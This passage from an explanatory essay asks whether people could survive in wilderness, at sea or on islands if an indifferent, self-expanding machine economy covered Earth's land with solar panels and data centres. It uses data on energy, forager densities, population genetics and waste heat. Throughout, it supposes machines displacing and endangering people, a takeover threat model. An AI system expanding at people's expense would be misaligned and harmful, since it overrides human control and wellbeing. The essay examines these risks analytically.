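| Deep seabed | Trial collection of metal-rich nodules in the Pacific in 2022 | An application for a US mining permit by The Metals Company in 2025 |

None of the data centres in the middle column is really remote. Phoenix has about five million people in its metropolitan area, Luleå is a port with cheap hydropower nearby, and the Hainan modules sit in shallow water close to shore. These data centres show that computers can run in these environments, but not that companies prefer remote sites to populated ones.

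Microsoft's undersea tests count against the idea that machines would avoid the ocean. In 2018 the company sank a sealed capsule of 864 servers off the Orkney Islands and left it there for two years. The servers failed at about one eighth the rate of similar ones on land, perhaps because the capsule held dry nitrogen instead of air and nobody went in to bump the equipment. Microsoft later dropped the project, so reliability alone was not enough to make the sea worthwhile. Seabed mining would take machines further out, to plains four or five kilometres below the open Pacific. People living on boats might never see those machines, but could still suffer if the mud the machines stirred up harmed fish.

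Companies have announced far more for orbit than for any of these places, but have put very little there so far. *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (Beals, 2026) announced the launch of Google's first test satellite for AI computing. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*, it carries four AI chips and has solar panels rated at about one kilowatt. Data centres on the ground use about 55 million times as much power. The satellite can run for only 15 minutes at a time, according to Engadget's *Google signs deal with Blue Origin to send satellite data centers* (2026). Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links. From early 2029, it plans to launch larger ones, each with about one rack of computers. Nvidia and SpaceX plan to launch a 500 kg orbital computer in 2027, according to UNN's *Nvidia and SpaceX are preparing to send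 a supercomputer into space* (2026).

SpaceX has a much bigger plan, and applied in January 2026 to launch up to a million computing satellites. According to a notice from the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), SpaceX described this as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use the full power of the Sun. The regulator approved the system in November, as Szondy (2026) reports in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. A million satellites is about 59 times as many as were in orbit when SpaceX applied, by Saxena's count. Assuming each supplied its computers with 100 kilowatts, together they would run on 100 GW, nearly twice what all data centres use now. But approval costs far less than launching the satellites, and is weak evidence of how many SpaceX will build.

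### How fast growth would fill the land

Today's data centres could run on a small patch of desert. Solar panels that covered the ground without gaps and turned 20% of average desert sunlight (200 W/m²) into electricity would yield 40 W/m². The 55 GW that data centres use would then take about 1,400 square kilometres, a square 37 km on a side. The Sahara covers about 9 million square kilometres and would yield 3.6 × 10¹⁴ W, about 6,500 times as much as data centres use now. Their power use would have to double almost 13 times to reach that level.

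This takes ln(6,500)/ln(1 + g) years, where g is the yearly growth rate. At 25% growth a year, that is 8.78/0.223, or about 39 years. The world's land area is about 16 times that of the Sahara, so covering all of it takes roughly four more doublings.

| Yearly growth in electricity use | Where the rate comes from | Years until use equals the Sahara's output | Further years to cover all land |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
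| 14% | IEA projection for data centres, 2025 to 2030 | 65 | 21 |
| 17% | All data centres in 2025 | 56 | 18 |
| 25% | Illustration | 39 | 12 |
| 50% | AI-focused data centres in 2025 | 22 | 7 |
| 100% | Doubling every year | 13 | 4 |

These figures are not forecasts, since fast growth usually slows as an industry gets large, although the world's solar capacity did grow by more than a third a year, on average, between 2000 and 2024. The table shows how little the size of the Earth matters. Growth of 25% a year would take 39 years to fill a desert, but only another 12 to fill the rest of the land. People in a refuge on the far side of the world would gain about a decade.

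Machines might take over farmland even sooner. Excluding cropland, Rehman and colleagues rate 5.6% of land as highly suitable, an area slightly smaller than the Sahara. Cropland of similar quality would add 75% to that area, and machines growing at 25% a year would need all of that cropland within about two and a half years of filling the other land.

The result depends more on how much energy the machines use at the start than on the yield of the panels. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (2024), a study of whether astronomers could spot solar farms on distant planets, estimates that panels supplying present human energy use would cover about 2.4% of Earth's land. This implies a yield of only about 6 W/m². At that yield, machines whose energy use grew by 25% a year would use up the Sahara eight or nine years sooner. But data centres are only a small part of what a machine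 economy would run. If machines also took over mines, factories and transport, and so started with all of today's human energy use, that use would have to double about four times to reach the Sahara's output, which would take 13 years at 25% a year.

People live in the Sahara, too. The researchers who chose it for their solar farms caution that "no significant area of the Earth is uninhabited". Its few million inhabitants would be among the first people to lose their land, well before people in forests or mountains noticed a change.

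### What could stop the growth sooner

Material shortages are the most familiar limit on growth. Solar panels covering the whole Sahara would have a peak capacity of about 1.8 million GW. Manufacturers use roughly 10 tonnes of silver per gigawatt, so the panels would need 18 million tonnes, about 700 years of mine output at the present rate. However, some manufacturers have begun to replace silver with copper. A shortage of one metal would slow growth only until engineers found a substitute, so growth would face a lasting limit only if several metals ran short at once and had no good substitutes. In the next few years, equipment shortages are more likely to be the problem. The IEA says that shortages of gas turbines, grid connections and memory chips are making the fastest growth scenarios less likely. These delays come from human companies and planning systems, and they might not hold back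 an economy that built its own turbines and chips.

Heat could also stop growth on the ground, though perhaps only after it had warmed the whole planet enough to endanger people.

People would be better off if machines found cheaper energy in space, where there is also far more room. By Bardi's figures, a panel in orbit receives about seven times as much sunlight as one at the best sites on the ground, and he thinks the practical advantage is closer to ten or fifteen times. Moravec said that sunlight and vacuum, though deadly to living things, are harmless to electronics, and that a small "seed" colony could turn an asteroid into a large factory using local material. If panels were more useful in orbit than on cloudy land in Europe, machines with a limited number of them would send them to orbit and might never use the cloudy land.

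Whether this happens depends on the cost of getting there. An orbital panel gets seven times the sunlight, so it is the better purchase once it costs less than seven times as much as one on the ground, including launch and repairs. For computing, the power supply, cooling and buildings for a data centre on the ground cost about $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, according to *Orbital Data Centers* (2026). If an orbital data centre weighed 20 kg per kilowatt, launch alone would cost $30,000 to $58,000 per kilowatt at the prices of $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram that Free Press Journal reports. At $200 per kilogram, the price at which Google thinks orbital computing could become feasible around 2035, launch would cost $4,000 per kilowatt.

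Cooling and communication are also difficult in orbit. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, and figures quoted by Saxena suggest that each megawatt of computing needs about 1,200 square metres of radiator. Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, compared how chips would be linked on the ground and in orbit. On the ground, layers of switches can connect any chip to any other, while satellites would have to pass data from neighbour to neighbour by laser. He concluded that orbit might work for running finished AI models but is unlikely to compete with the ground for training the largest ones, which requires huge numbers of chips to exchange data constantly.

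These problems may well be temporary. The more serious objection is that machines can build in space and still keep building on Earth. Until they can make rockets, satellites and chips from lunar or asteroid material, every expansion in orbit means more mines and factories on the ground. Bardi accepts that some mining on Earth might continue even after that. Machines would leave poor land alone only if every panel they could make had a better use elsewhere. If they could make panels faster than they could launch them, the surplus would still be worth putting on the ground. The danger to people is greatest while machines can already cover the land but cannot yet easily leave it.

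Finally, machines might not need much energy. An AI system with a modest task, such as maintaining a fixed number of computers, could finish building and stop. Better technology would then reduce the land it needed. So far, efficiency gains have not reduced total electricity use. The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year, yet data centres' electricity use rose by 17% in 2025. It rose because people used AI more and gave it tasks that can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. That demand came from human customers. Electricity use might follow a different pattern in a machine economy without them, provided that its fastest-growing systems also had modest goals.

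## How many people wilderness and ocean could support

People could survive on land that machines never use only if they could feed themselves there. Much of it would be poor farmland that could feed far fewer people than you would expect from its area.

### What one person needs

A human body uses about 100 W, or about 2,100 kilocalories of food a day. Foragers, people who live by hunting, gathering and fishing, are more active and eat about 2,500. Each person also needs two or three litres of drinking water a day, and aid agencies plan for about 15 litres to cover cooking and washing too. Burning 1.5 kg of dry wood a day, a modest amount for cooking and warmth, releases about 280 W, more than twice the energy in the food. Everyone needs tools for cutting, digging, carrying and hunting, and people in cold places also need warm clothing and shelter.

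In most wild places, food runs short before wood does. Most of what grows in a forest is wood and leaves, which people cannot digest. Animals turn some of it into meat, but they use most of the energy to move and keep warm. In one European forest, the plants above ground outweighed the plant-eating mammals by about 6,300 to 1, according to *Biomass distribution of sympatric mammals in a European temperate forest*. Each square kilometre held 1.38 tonnes of living mammals, mostly deer. Human hunters would compete with wolves for these animals. If the hunters could kill a fifth of the mammals' total weight each year without shrinking the herds, and half of each carcass was edible, they would get 138 kg of meat per square kilometre, or about 200,000 kilocalories. A forager eats about 900,000 kilocalories a year, so someone living on meat alone would need more than four square kilometres of this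 forest.

Hunting in a new place could also be misleadingly good for the first few years. *Underperformance of African Protected Area Networks* reports that areas of Zambia without settlements had 1,755 kg of wild hoofed animals per square kilometre, while areas with settlements had 268 kg. Hunting probably accounts for much of the difference, though people may also have settled where there was already less game.

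### How densely foragers have lived

Recorded forager population densities vary more than a thousandfold. They range from one person per 400 square kilometres to almost four per square kilometre in D-PLACE's *Population density (persons per square km)*, an online version of figures that the archaeologist Lewis Binford compiled.

Tallavaara, Eronen and Luoto (2017), in *Productivity, biodiversity, and pathogens influence the global hunter-gatherer population density*, found that plant growth, the variety of species and the burden of disease all strongly influence how densely hunter-gatherers live. They combined Binford's figures with those of the anthropologist Robert Kelly, covering about 300 groups. Up to 1,370 grams of plant growth per square metre per year, each extra 240 grams roughly doubles population density, and beyond that extra growth brings no increase. Their fitted line gives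 about 2 people per 100 square kilometres at 300 grams and about 44 at 1,370 grams, though real groups commonly differ from it by a factor of three or four. Disease begins to rise at almost the same point where density levels off, which may be one reason why rainforests do not feed more foragers. Another is that much of the fruit grows high in the canopy.

The length of the growing season also matters. Where winter or drought stops growth for months, people run out of edible plants and have to live on animals, so the supply of animals limits the number of people, however rich the summer is. In simulations of foraging in today's climate, population density averages 19 people per 100 square kilometres where people mostly gather and 4 where they mostly hunt. Records of 215 real groups in *Sustainable human population density in Western Europe* fit this pattern. Doubling plant growth goes with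 about 3.6 times as many people among gatherers, but only 1.9 times as many among hunters. This is a problem for anyone who plans to retreat north, because foragers depend heavily on hunting in tundra and Siberian forest, where solar panels do worst.

These records are an imperfect guide to how newcomers would do. Many of the groups had metal tools or traded for farmed food, which let more of them live on the same land. Others had already lost people to introduced diseases.

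### An estimate for the remaining wilderness

Recent maps show different amounts of remaining wild land, partly because researchers define it differently. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) divides land into cropland, grazing land, forestry, built-up land and wilderness. It classes about 47 million square kilometres as wilderness in 2020, including bare rock and sand, or 36% of the land it covers. *Global extent and change in human modification of terrestrial ecosystems* (Theobald, Oakleaf and colleagues, 2025) puts 43% of land outside Antarctica, or roughly 56 million square kilometres, in its least modified class in about 2022. That class includes many places where people already live, because Theobald and colleagues chose not to map traditional hunting and shifting cultivation.

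Wild land is also less productive than average. Based on Matej and colleagues' totals, wilderness grows about 320 grams of plant carbon per square metre per year, while the land people use would grow about 560 grams if left alone.

Forest is the most productive large part of the wilderness. In 2025, the IFL Mapping Team mapped 10.9 million square kilometres of large forests that show little sign of human activity. More than 65% of this area is in Canada, Russia and Brazil, according to the research organisation WRI, which also reports growing damage from oil and gas production in Siberia and gold mining in South America. Over 2 million square kilometres of wilderness of all kinds disappeared between 2000 and 2018, according to *Functional saturation of Earth's habitable domains*.

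The table starts from 47 million square kilometres, counts 11 million as forest and roughly divides the rest among other environments. "Coast" means a strip 10 km wide along 50,000 km of wild shore. The densities are round numbers within the recorded range.

| Environment | Area (million km²) | People per 100 km², low to high | Total, low case | Total, high case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forest | 11 | 2 to 20 | 220,000 | 2,200,000 |
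| Tundra and open northern woodland | 12 | 0.5 to 3 | 60,000 | 360,000 |
| Desert | 18 | 0.3 to 3 | 54,000 | 540,000 |
| Grassland, savanna and wetland | 5.5 | 3 to 20 | 165,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Coast | 0.5 | 10 to 100 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| All wilderness | 47 | | about 550,000 | 4,700,000 |

A different method gives a similar answer. Published estimates of how many foragers the whole world could feed range from about 7 million to 17 million. Wilderness would account for about a quarter of the world's plant growth if people used no land, which suggests it could feed about a quarter as many foragers, or 2 to 4 million. For comparison, estimates of the world's population before farming range from 1 million to 20 million.

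Even the high case is one person for every 1,700 now alive, and the low case is about one for every 15,000. Both assume that machines leave all of the wilderness alone. If machines left only the tundra and the northern half of the forest, and people lived in both at tundra densities, the total would be between 90,000 and 525,000 people.

The population would probably also rise and fall. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* reviews simulations in which people deplete their food supply, decline in number, and recover as the food recovers. A refuge that held 50,000 people on average might hold far fewer in some decades.

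### Herding and farming

Herders and farmers can live much more densely than foragers. Cattle and camel herders on dry African grassland often number one to five per square kilometre, although reindeer herders in the Arctic are far sparser. Shifting cultivators, who clear a patch of forest, farm it for a few years and move on, often reach ten or more. Around 1300, England used oxen, horses and manure to feed four or five million people, or about 35 per square kilometre.

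If shifting cultivators lived on 5 million square kilometres of tropical forest at ten per square kilometre, they would number 50 million, about ten times the high estimate for foragers in all the world's wilderness. That is still only one for every 160 people alive today. The figure is also optimistic, because much of this forest floods or has poor soil, and machines may use its sunlight and metal ores. Machines are less likely to use land in the far north, but summers there are too short for most crops, though barley and potatoes grow in some sheltered valleys.

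Farmers now feed eight billion people from about 16 million square kilometres of cropland, plus pasture and fisheries. That is about 500 people per square kilometre of cropland, but roughly half of humanity depends on crops grown with factory-made nitrogen fertiliser. People who fled to the wilderness with seed could not farm this way. Many would struggle even with older methods, because seed from modern hybrid crops does not breed true, and they would need food until the first harvest.

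### Living at sea

The ocean covers 71% of the planet, but most of it produces little food. The open ocean grows much less plant matter per square kilometer than the average on land, and nearly all of it is microscopic algae. Tiny animals eat the algae, small fish eat the tiny animals, and larger fish eat the small ones. Only about a tenth of the energy passes on at each step, so about a thousandth of the energy in the algae reaches the larger fish.

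Fishing fleets land about 80 million tonnes of wild sea fish a year, mostly from waters near coasts. If half of that weight is edible and provides 1,000 kilocalories per kilogram, it would supply all the calories needed by about 44 million people. Crews without diesel engines and factory-made nets would catch much less.

No known population has lived at sea for generations without using the shore. Several peoples of Southeast Asia have lived and raised children largely on boats, including the Moken of Myanmar and Thailand and the Sama-Bajau of the Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia. But they went ashore for fresh water and firewood, built their boats from forest timber, and traded fish and sea cucumbers for rice and other goods. Many Moken families also spent the monsoon on land.

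Seasteading projects, which aim to build permanent settlements at sea, have not changed this. In 2019 a couple lived for about two months in a floating cabin off Phuket before the Thai navy removed it. In early 2025 the German engineer Rüdiger Koch completed 120 days in an underwater capsule off Panama. Boats brought his food. Companies on land built both structures. A plan for floating homes in French Polynesia collapsed in 2018 after the local government withdrew its support.

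People at sea could collect rain and catch fish, but they would have trouble keeping a vessel afloat. Salt water corrodes steel, shipworms eat wood, and the open sea has almost no timber or metal for repairs. A fleet stocked with spare parts might last for decades, but its crews would eventually need a harbour.

Small islands are a better prospect than boats. People have lived on Tikopia, a remote island of about five square kilometres in the Solomon Islands, for almost 3,000 years. In recent centuries, its gardens, fruit trees and reefs have fed about a thousand people. But the islanders sailed to neighbouring islands, so they were not completely isolated. They also kept their numbers down with strict customs that included infanticide.

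### How small a population can be

Preserving the species does not require millions of people. A *minimum viable population* is the smallest population with a stated chance of lasting a stated time. *Implications of the prevalence and magnitude of sustained declines* (Green, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) describes the required chance of extinction as "acceptably low", so someone must decide what is acceptable. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* uses a 99% chance of lasting 100 years. A population that faced the same risk every century would have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 37% chance of lasting 10,000.

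Inbreeding is one danger. Geneticists measure it using the *effective population size*, Nₑ, which is the size of an ideal, randomly mating population that would lose genetic variation at the same rate as the real one. Each generation, the population loses 1/(2Nₑ) of its variation. A population with an effective size of 50 loses about 18% in 20 generations, or roughly 500 years for people, while one with an effective size of 500 loses about 2%.

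In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed a rule of thumb that a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid inbreeding problems in the short term and 500 to stay adaptable in the long term. Other researchers want to double both numbers, as *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation* explains. Proposals for the long-term figure once ranged from 500 to 5,000 but have mostly settled between 500 and 1,000, according to *Population Size in Evolutionary Biology Is More Than the Effective Size*. The effective size of a human population is perhaps a third of the number of people, because some have no children and others have many, so the long-term figure would mean about 1,500 to 3,000 people.

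An effective population size under 500 does not mean that extinction is close. The otters of England and Wales are below that size, yet their population has been expanding. They may, however, adapt less well to later changes.

Brief population crashes also do lasting genetic damage. Over many generations, the effective size is close to the harmonic mean of the sizes in each generation, which gives the most weight to the smallest. If a population has an effective size of 1,000 for nine generations and 50 for one, its long-term effective size is 10/(9/1,000 + 1/50), or about 345. Pertoldi and colleagues proposed using the harmonic mean to set minimum sizes in *On the brink between extinction and persistence*. One of their reviewers, Mark Schwartz, objected to setting any minimum because it encourages managers to aim for the lowest number, where mistakes do the most harm. The same objection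 applies to planning a human refuge for exactly 1,500 people.

Small groups can also die out by bad luck. If a band has ten births in a generation, the chance that all the children will be the same sex is 1 in 512. Foragers have usually avoided this by belonging to a larger network of bands. According to *Reconstructing social networks of Late Glacial and Holocene hunter–gatherers*, prehistoric bands usually had 20 to 40 members and belonged to regional groups whose members met and shared information. Bands that hid far apart would lose this protection.

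Epidemics, volcanic winters and failed hunts are especially dangerous because they can strike everyone at once. If each disaster killed 90% of the people and the next came before they recovered, 5,000 people would become 500, then 50, then 5. Starting with ten times as many people would let them survive only one more disaster. Published estimates of the smallest population that could survive vary widely, largely because calculations that consider only short-term inbreeding can give a hundred or so individuals, while those that include disasters and long-term adaptation can give many thousands.

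Small groups of people have had mixed luck surviving. Pitcairn Island in the Pacific started with 28 settlers in 1790, and although most of the men soon died violently, it had almost 200 people by 1856. On nearby Henderson Island, a small Polynesian community lasted for several centuries but disappeared after canoe trade with its neighbours stopped.

### Skills that small groups lose

Tasmania provides the best evidence that a few thousand people can survive alone for thousands of years. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 8,000 years ago, and its people had no known outside contact until Europeans arrived. An article quoted in Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012) puts their number at about 4,000 in the 18th century, though other estimates are higher. Archaeological and historical evidence suggests that they lost many technologies while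 isolated, including bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishing spears, nets and spear-throwers.

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, explained this with a model of learning. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better, and the best of them becomes the example for the next generation. A larger group produces more of these rare improvements. In each generation, average skill changes by

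Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much the copies vary. The group keeps its skill only if Δz is zero or more, which requires at least e^(α/β − 0.577) learners. If α is five times β, as it might be for a simple skill, 84 learners are enough. If α is nine times β, the group needs about 4,600. *Chapter 13 Demography*, a textbook account, explains that the same way of learning can therefore preserve simple skills while complex ones disappear. *Model 9*, a teaching version of the model, points out that small populations also lose skills purely by chance, for example if the only person who knows how to make nets drowns before teaching anyone.

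The model may exaggerate how much population size matters. Vaesen objects in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* that it relies on strong assumptions about how skill varies among learners and how selectively they choose whom to copy. If children mostly learn from their parents, for example, the best toolmaker on the island has little effect on what most of them learn. Comparisons between real peoples give mixed results. Larger island populations in the Pacific tended to have more kinds of fishing tools, but among foragers elsewhere, climate and the risk of going hungry often predict the number of tools better than population size does.

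The loss of tools and skills in Tasmania also has other explanations. As the climate warmed after the ice age, people had less need for fitted clothing and the bone tools used to make it. They may have given up fishing because seals and shellfish provided more food for the same effort. They still made wooden spears, baskets and canoes of bark or reeds, and they survived for thousands of years with this simpler set of tools.

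The Inuit of north-west Greenland, who numbered a few hundred at most, are a clearer case of harmful loss. In the early 19th century, an epidemic killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears. The survivors needed these tools but went without them for decades, until migrants from Baffin Island taught them how to make them again in the 1860s. This suggests that contact between refuges would be worth some risk, even though it would spread disease and make people easier to find.

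### Tools, medicines and salvage

Unlike the Tasmanians, people leaving an industrial society could preserve some of their knowledge in writing. A manual can explain how to make soap or why to boil water, but it is less help with smelting, tanning or boatbuilding, which people learn mainly by practising beside someone who knows how.

Groups of a few thousand could probably keep pottery, weaving, woodworking and simple metalwork. Villagers in Africa and Europe smelted iron ore with charcoal in clay furnaces for more than 2,000 years. A refuge without ore would need to trade for iron or use scrap. Clean water, soap, stitches and splints would save lives, and willow bark and opium poppies would relieve pain. But people could not make insulin, modern vaccines or most antibiotics without laboratories and a chain of suppliers. About nine million people now have type 1 diabetes, and most would die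 within weeks without insulin.

Salvage could delay some of these losses for a long time and others hardly at all. The periods below are approximate and depend heavily on damp, heat and use.

| Material | How long it might stay useful | Replacement without industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thick steel, such as rails and beams | Decades to centuries | Iron smelted with charcoal |
| Copper, aluminium and glass | Centuries | Copper, if there is ore |
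| Solar panels | 25 to 40 years, often with new electronics | None |
| Rechargeable batteries | 5 to 15 years | None |
| Petrol and diesel | Months to a few years | Plant oils and gas from wood |
| Dry tablets | Years, sometimes decades | Medicinal plants, for some conditions |
| Insulin | Weeks when warm, a few years in a refrigerator | None |

Steel is so abundant that a small population could hardly use it up. A kilometre of railway track contains about 120 tonnes. If a million people each wore out a kilogram of steel a year, they would need only about 8 km of track annually, and the world has more than a million kilometres. Rust would destroy the rails long before people ran out of them. Distance is a bigger problem, since most scrap lies in cities and along transport routes that machines might occupy. Machines could also collect this scrap, because it usually contains far more metal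 than ore does, and a refuge that depended on salvage would then have to compete with them for it.

### Room for the species and for people now alive

Even if machines took nearly all the wilderness, the remainder could probably feed enough people to preserve the species. One percent of it is about 470,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Sweden. At the average densities in the earlier estimate, that would feed between 5,500 and 47,000 foragers. The lower figure is above the genetic minimum of 1,500 to 3,000, but it leaves little margin for a major epidemic or a run of bad winters. People in different parts of the refuge would also need to be able to meet and marry. If machines left only small areas of desert and ice, the land might not support 3,000 people, the higher estimate of the genetic minimum.

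Wild food would make almost no difference to most people now alive. If people killed all 20 million tonnes of the world's wild land mammals and ate half the weight, each person would get about 1.25 kg of meat, less than one day's food. Those who did find a place in the wilderness would face much harder lives. In the forager societies that anthropologists have studied, roughly four in ten children died before age 15.

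The most likely survivors would be people who already live in places machines do not use, including Arctic hunters, reindeer herders and forest farmers. They have the skills to live there and know where to find food in bad years. Millions of hungry refugees from the cities could be a more immediate danger to them than the machines.

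## Why people in remote places still share heat, air and water with machines

Arctic hunters and reindeer herders could keep all their land and still become unable to live on it. Winds spread air from an industrial region around its hemisphere within weeks and into the other hemisphere within about a year, and ocean currents spread water more slowly. People in a refuge therefore depend on what machines do elsewhere, even if no machine comes near them.

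### How waste heat warms the planet

Energy used by machines or people ends up as *waste heat*. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and a warmer surface radiates more. If machines add heat, the planet warms until it radiates as much energy as it gains.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, write this balance, for an average square metre of the Earth's surface, as

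S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

The left side is the heat coming in and the right side is the heat going out. The symbols have these meanings:

- S is the sunlight arriving above the atmosphere, 1,360 W/m². The 4 is there because a sphere has four times the area of the disc that catches the light.
- A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3.
- Q is the waste heat per square metre, averaged over land and sea.
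- T is the surface temperature in kelvins, which are the same size as degrees Celsius but start at absolute zero. It is now about 288 K, or 15°C.
- σ is a physical constant, and τ allows for the greenhouse gases that send some of the radiation back down.

The Earth absorbs 1,360 × 0.7 / 4 = 238 W/m² of sunlight. Without waste heat, 238 = τσT₀⁴, where T₀ is the temperature the planet would then have. Dividing the first equation by this one removes τ and σ and leaves

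(T/T₀)⁴ = 1 + Q/238

For ten degrees of warming, T/T₀ is 298/288. Its fourth power is 1.146, so Q is about 35 W/m². *Limits to economic growth* (2022), by the physicist Thomas Murphy, treats the greenhouse effect a little differently, and its formula gives about 40 W/m². A middle value of 38 W/m² is good enough here.

People now use 2 × 10¹³ W. Spread over the Earth's 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, the waste heat is about 0.04 W/m², which warms the planet by roughly a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap 2.7 W/m², almost 70 times as much. Waste heat therefore hardly matters today, and ten degrees of warming would take about 950 times present energy use. Energy use would grow that much in about 300 years at 2.3% a year, or about 70 years at 10%. These times come from the formula used earlier for solar farms, here ln(950)/ln(1 + g).

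Murphy chose a growth rate of 2.3% a year because it multiplies energy use by ten each century and is close to the historical rate. He calculated that at this rate the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He does not expect this to happen, and in an earlier blog post, *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), he called his assumptions "deeply flawed". He wanted to show that growth in energy use on Earth has to stop.

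Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, apply similar reasoning to AI, which they think could raise growth in electricity use from 3% to 15% a year. Starting from today's average temperature and energy use, their formula gives about 310 years to reach boiling point at 3% growth and 62 years at 15%. The 62-year figure is too short because the 15% growth applies only to AI, which uses about 0.3% of the world's energy. At that rate, AI would need roughly 40 years to match all present energy use. One of the two writers works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit if industry moved into space.

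### How much warming people could survive

Rising heat would endanger people long before water boiled. Balbi and Lingam take three thresholds from earlier research. The table shows the result of their formula for each threshold, with energy use growing from the present human level.

| Average warming | Possible result | Added heat (W/m²) | Multiple of present energy use | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 10% | Years at 25% |
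| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6°C | Collapse of many ecosystems, if the warming is fast | 20 | 510 | 270 | 65 | 28 |
| 12°C | Dangerous heat for people over large areas | 42 | 1,060 | 310 | 73 | 31 |
| 42°C | The planet starts to lose its water to space | 172 | 4,300 | 370 | 88 | 38 |

Twelve degrees of warming might leave some refuges livable. About 50 million years ago, the world was roughly that much warmer than before industry, and alligators lived on what is now Ellesmere Island in the Canadian Arctic. People in northern Siberia might cope with such a climate better than people in the tropics, where about 40% of humanity lives. But plants and animals would have only decades to adjust, far less time than they had to adjust to that earlier warmth. Machine growth would also have to stop at 12 degrees. Warming of 42 degrees takes about four times as much heat, and machines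 growing at 25% a year would produce that much in another six or seven years.

The formula probably makes the danger look too distant because it leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which traps more heat. When Balbi and Lingam compared it with a climate simulation for the mainland United States and western Europe, the formula gave 0.36 degrees of warming and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54. The gap may be much larger at higher temperatures. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, cite climate models in which 10% to 21% more sunlight, or somewhat more, sets off a *runaway greenhouse*, in which heat evaporates water and the vapour traps still more heat. That corresponds to about 24 to 50 W/m² of added heat. In the more sensitive models, the heat that the formula equates with ten degrees of warming would be enough to leave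 nowhere to live.

### Which power sources heat the planet

Solar panels on the ground are different because they use sunlight that would have reached Earth anyway. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) calls solar and wind power for computing "thermodynamically safe" on the grounds that they only redirect heat the planet already receives. This is nearly right for wind, but Balbi and Lingam point out that solar panels add heat by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. For an ideal panel that reflects nothing and turns all the light into useful power, they find that the extra heat is at most about 30% of the power.

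Real solar panels add heat in bright deserts because they reflect only about 10% of sunlight, while sand reflects about 35%. Where sunlight averages 200 W/m², a panel absorbs an extra 50 W/m² and produces about 40 W/m² of electricity. Some of the light that sand reflects never escapes to space, so the extra heat is roughly equal to the electricity. Covering the whole Sahara with panels would add at most 0.9 W/m² of heat averaged over the globe, a third of what greenhouse gases trap now, and would supply 18 times present human energy use. Panels that replaced dark forest would displace the people living there but change reflection very little.

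Fission and fusion heat the Earth by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in atoms. A typical nuclear plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so each watt of electricity adds about three watts of heat, including the watt that customers use. Power beamed down from satellites also adds heat, because it comes from sunlight that would have missed the planet. Computers in orbit add almost no heat to Earth if they send down only data, as Bardi expects.

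Two of the conditions for survival, unused land and a tolerable temperature, can conflict. Machines that ran on solar power would run out of land before they overheated the planet, since panels covering all land would supply at most about 290 times present human energy use. Fusion would need much less land. If fusion plants were as compact as today's nuclear plants, which produce about a gigawatt of heat per square kilometre, generating 950 times present energy use would take about 19 million square kilometres, or an eighth of the world's land. Factories would need more land, but huge areas of forest and tundra could still be unused on a planet at least ten degrees hotter.

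Burning fossil fuels would warm remote places sooner than waste heat would. Within a few months, the carbon dioxide from burning coal traps more heat than the fire gave off, and it keeps trapping heat for centuries. A machine economy that used gas turbines during its early growth could warm distant refuges by several degrees while its waste heat was still negligible.

Energy use might never grow this much. Abbot and Malani calculate that if the human population stopped growing and efficiency kept improving at its recent rate, incomes could keep rising while energy use grew by only 0.53% a year. The heat limit would then be 1,500 to 2,000 years away. But this estimate assumes a stable human population, and the number of machines would keep growing if machines built more machines.

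Blocking sunlight would not help for long either. To offset 38 W/m² of waste heat, machines would have to block about 16% of the sunlight that the Earth now absorbs, and twice as much once waste heat doubled again. Blocking all of it would kill every plant and gain the machines about nine years at 25% growth.

Moving power generation and industry into space would solve the problem, as both pairs of researchers say. Otherwise, growth on the ground has to stop at some point. An indifferent machine economy would stop growing when the heat became a problem for machines, which could be long after it became a problem for people.

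### Pollution in remote places

Industrial chemicals have already reached most of the places people might flee to. PFAS are long-lasting compounds used in non-stick pans, firefighting foam and chip factories, and chemists have found them in rain and snow from Tibet to Antarctica. Ice in Greenland contains lead from Roman silver smelting and much more from twentieth-century petrol. Shrimp-like animals from the Mariana Trench, about ten kilometres down in the Pacific, contain PCBs, which manufacturers once used in electrical equipment. Companies made only about 1.3 million tonnes of PCBs before most countries banned them, which is less than a thousandth of the weight of steel the world now makes in a year.

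People far from a source of pollution can be more exposed to it than people nearby. In the late 1980s, researchers found that Inuit women in Arctic Quebec had about five times as much PCB in their breast milk as women in southern Quebec. Cold air helps such chemicals settle in the Arctic, and animals store much of what their prey had stored. People who ate seals and whales therefore got concentrated doses of chemicals from factories thousands of kilometres away. Similarly, most of the gases that damaged the ozone layer came from the northern hemisphere, but the largest hole opened over Antarctica.

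Pollution reaches remote places, but usually in small amounts. A litre of rain in Tibet contains about 0.055 billionths of a gram of one common PFAS compound. This is about 14 times the 2022 US health guideline but about one seventieth of the legal limit the US set for drinking water in 2024. No remote population has died out from such doses, and the Inuit of Arctic Quebec have grown in number.

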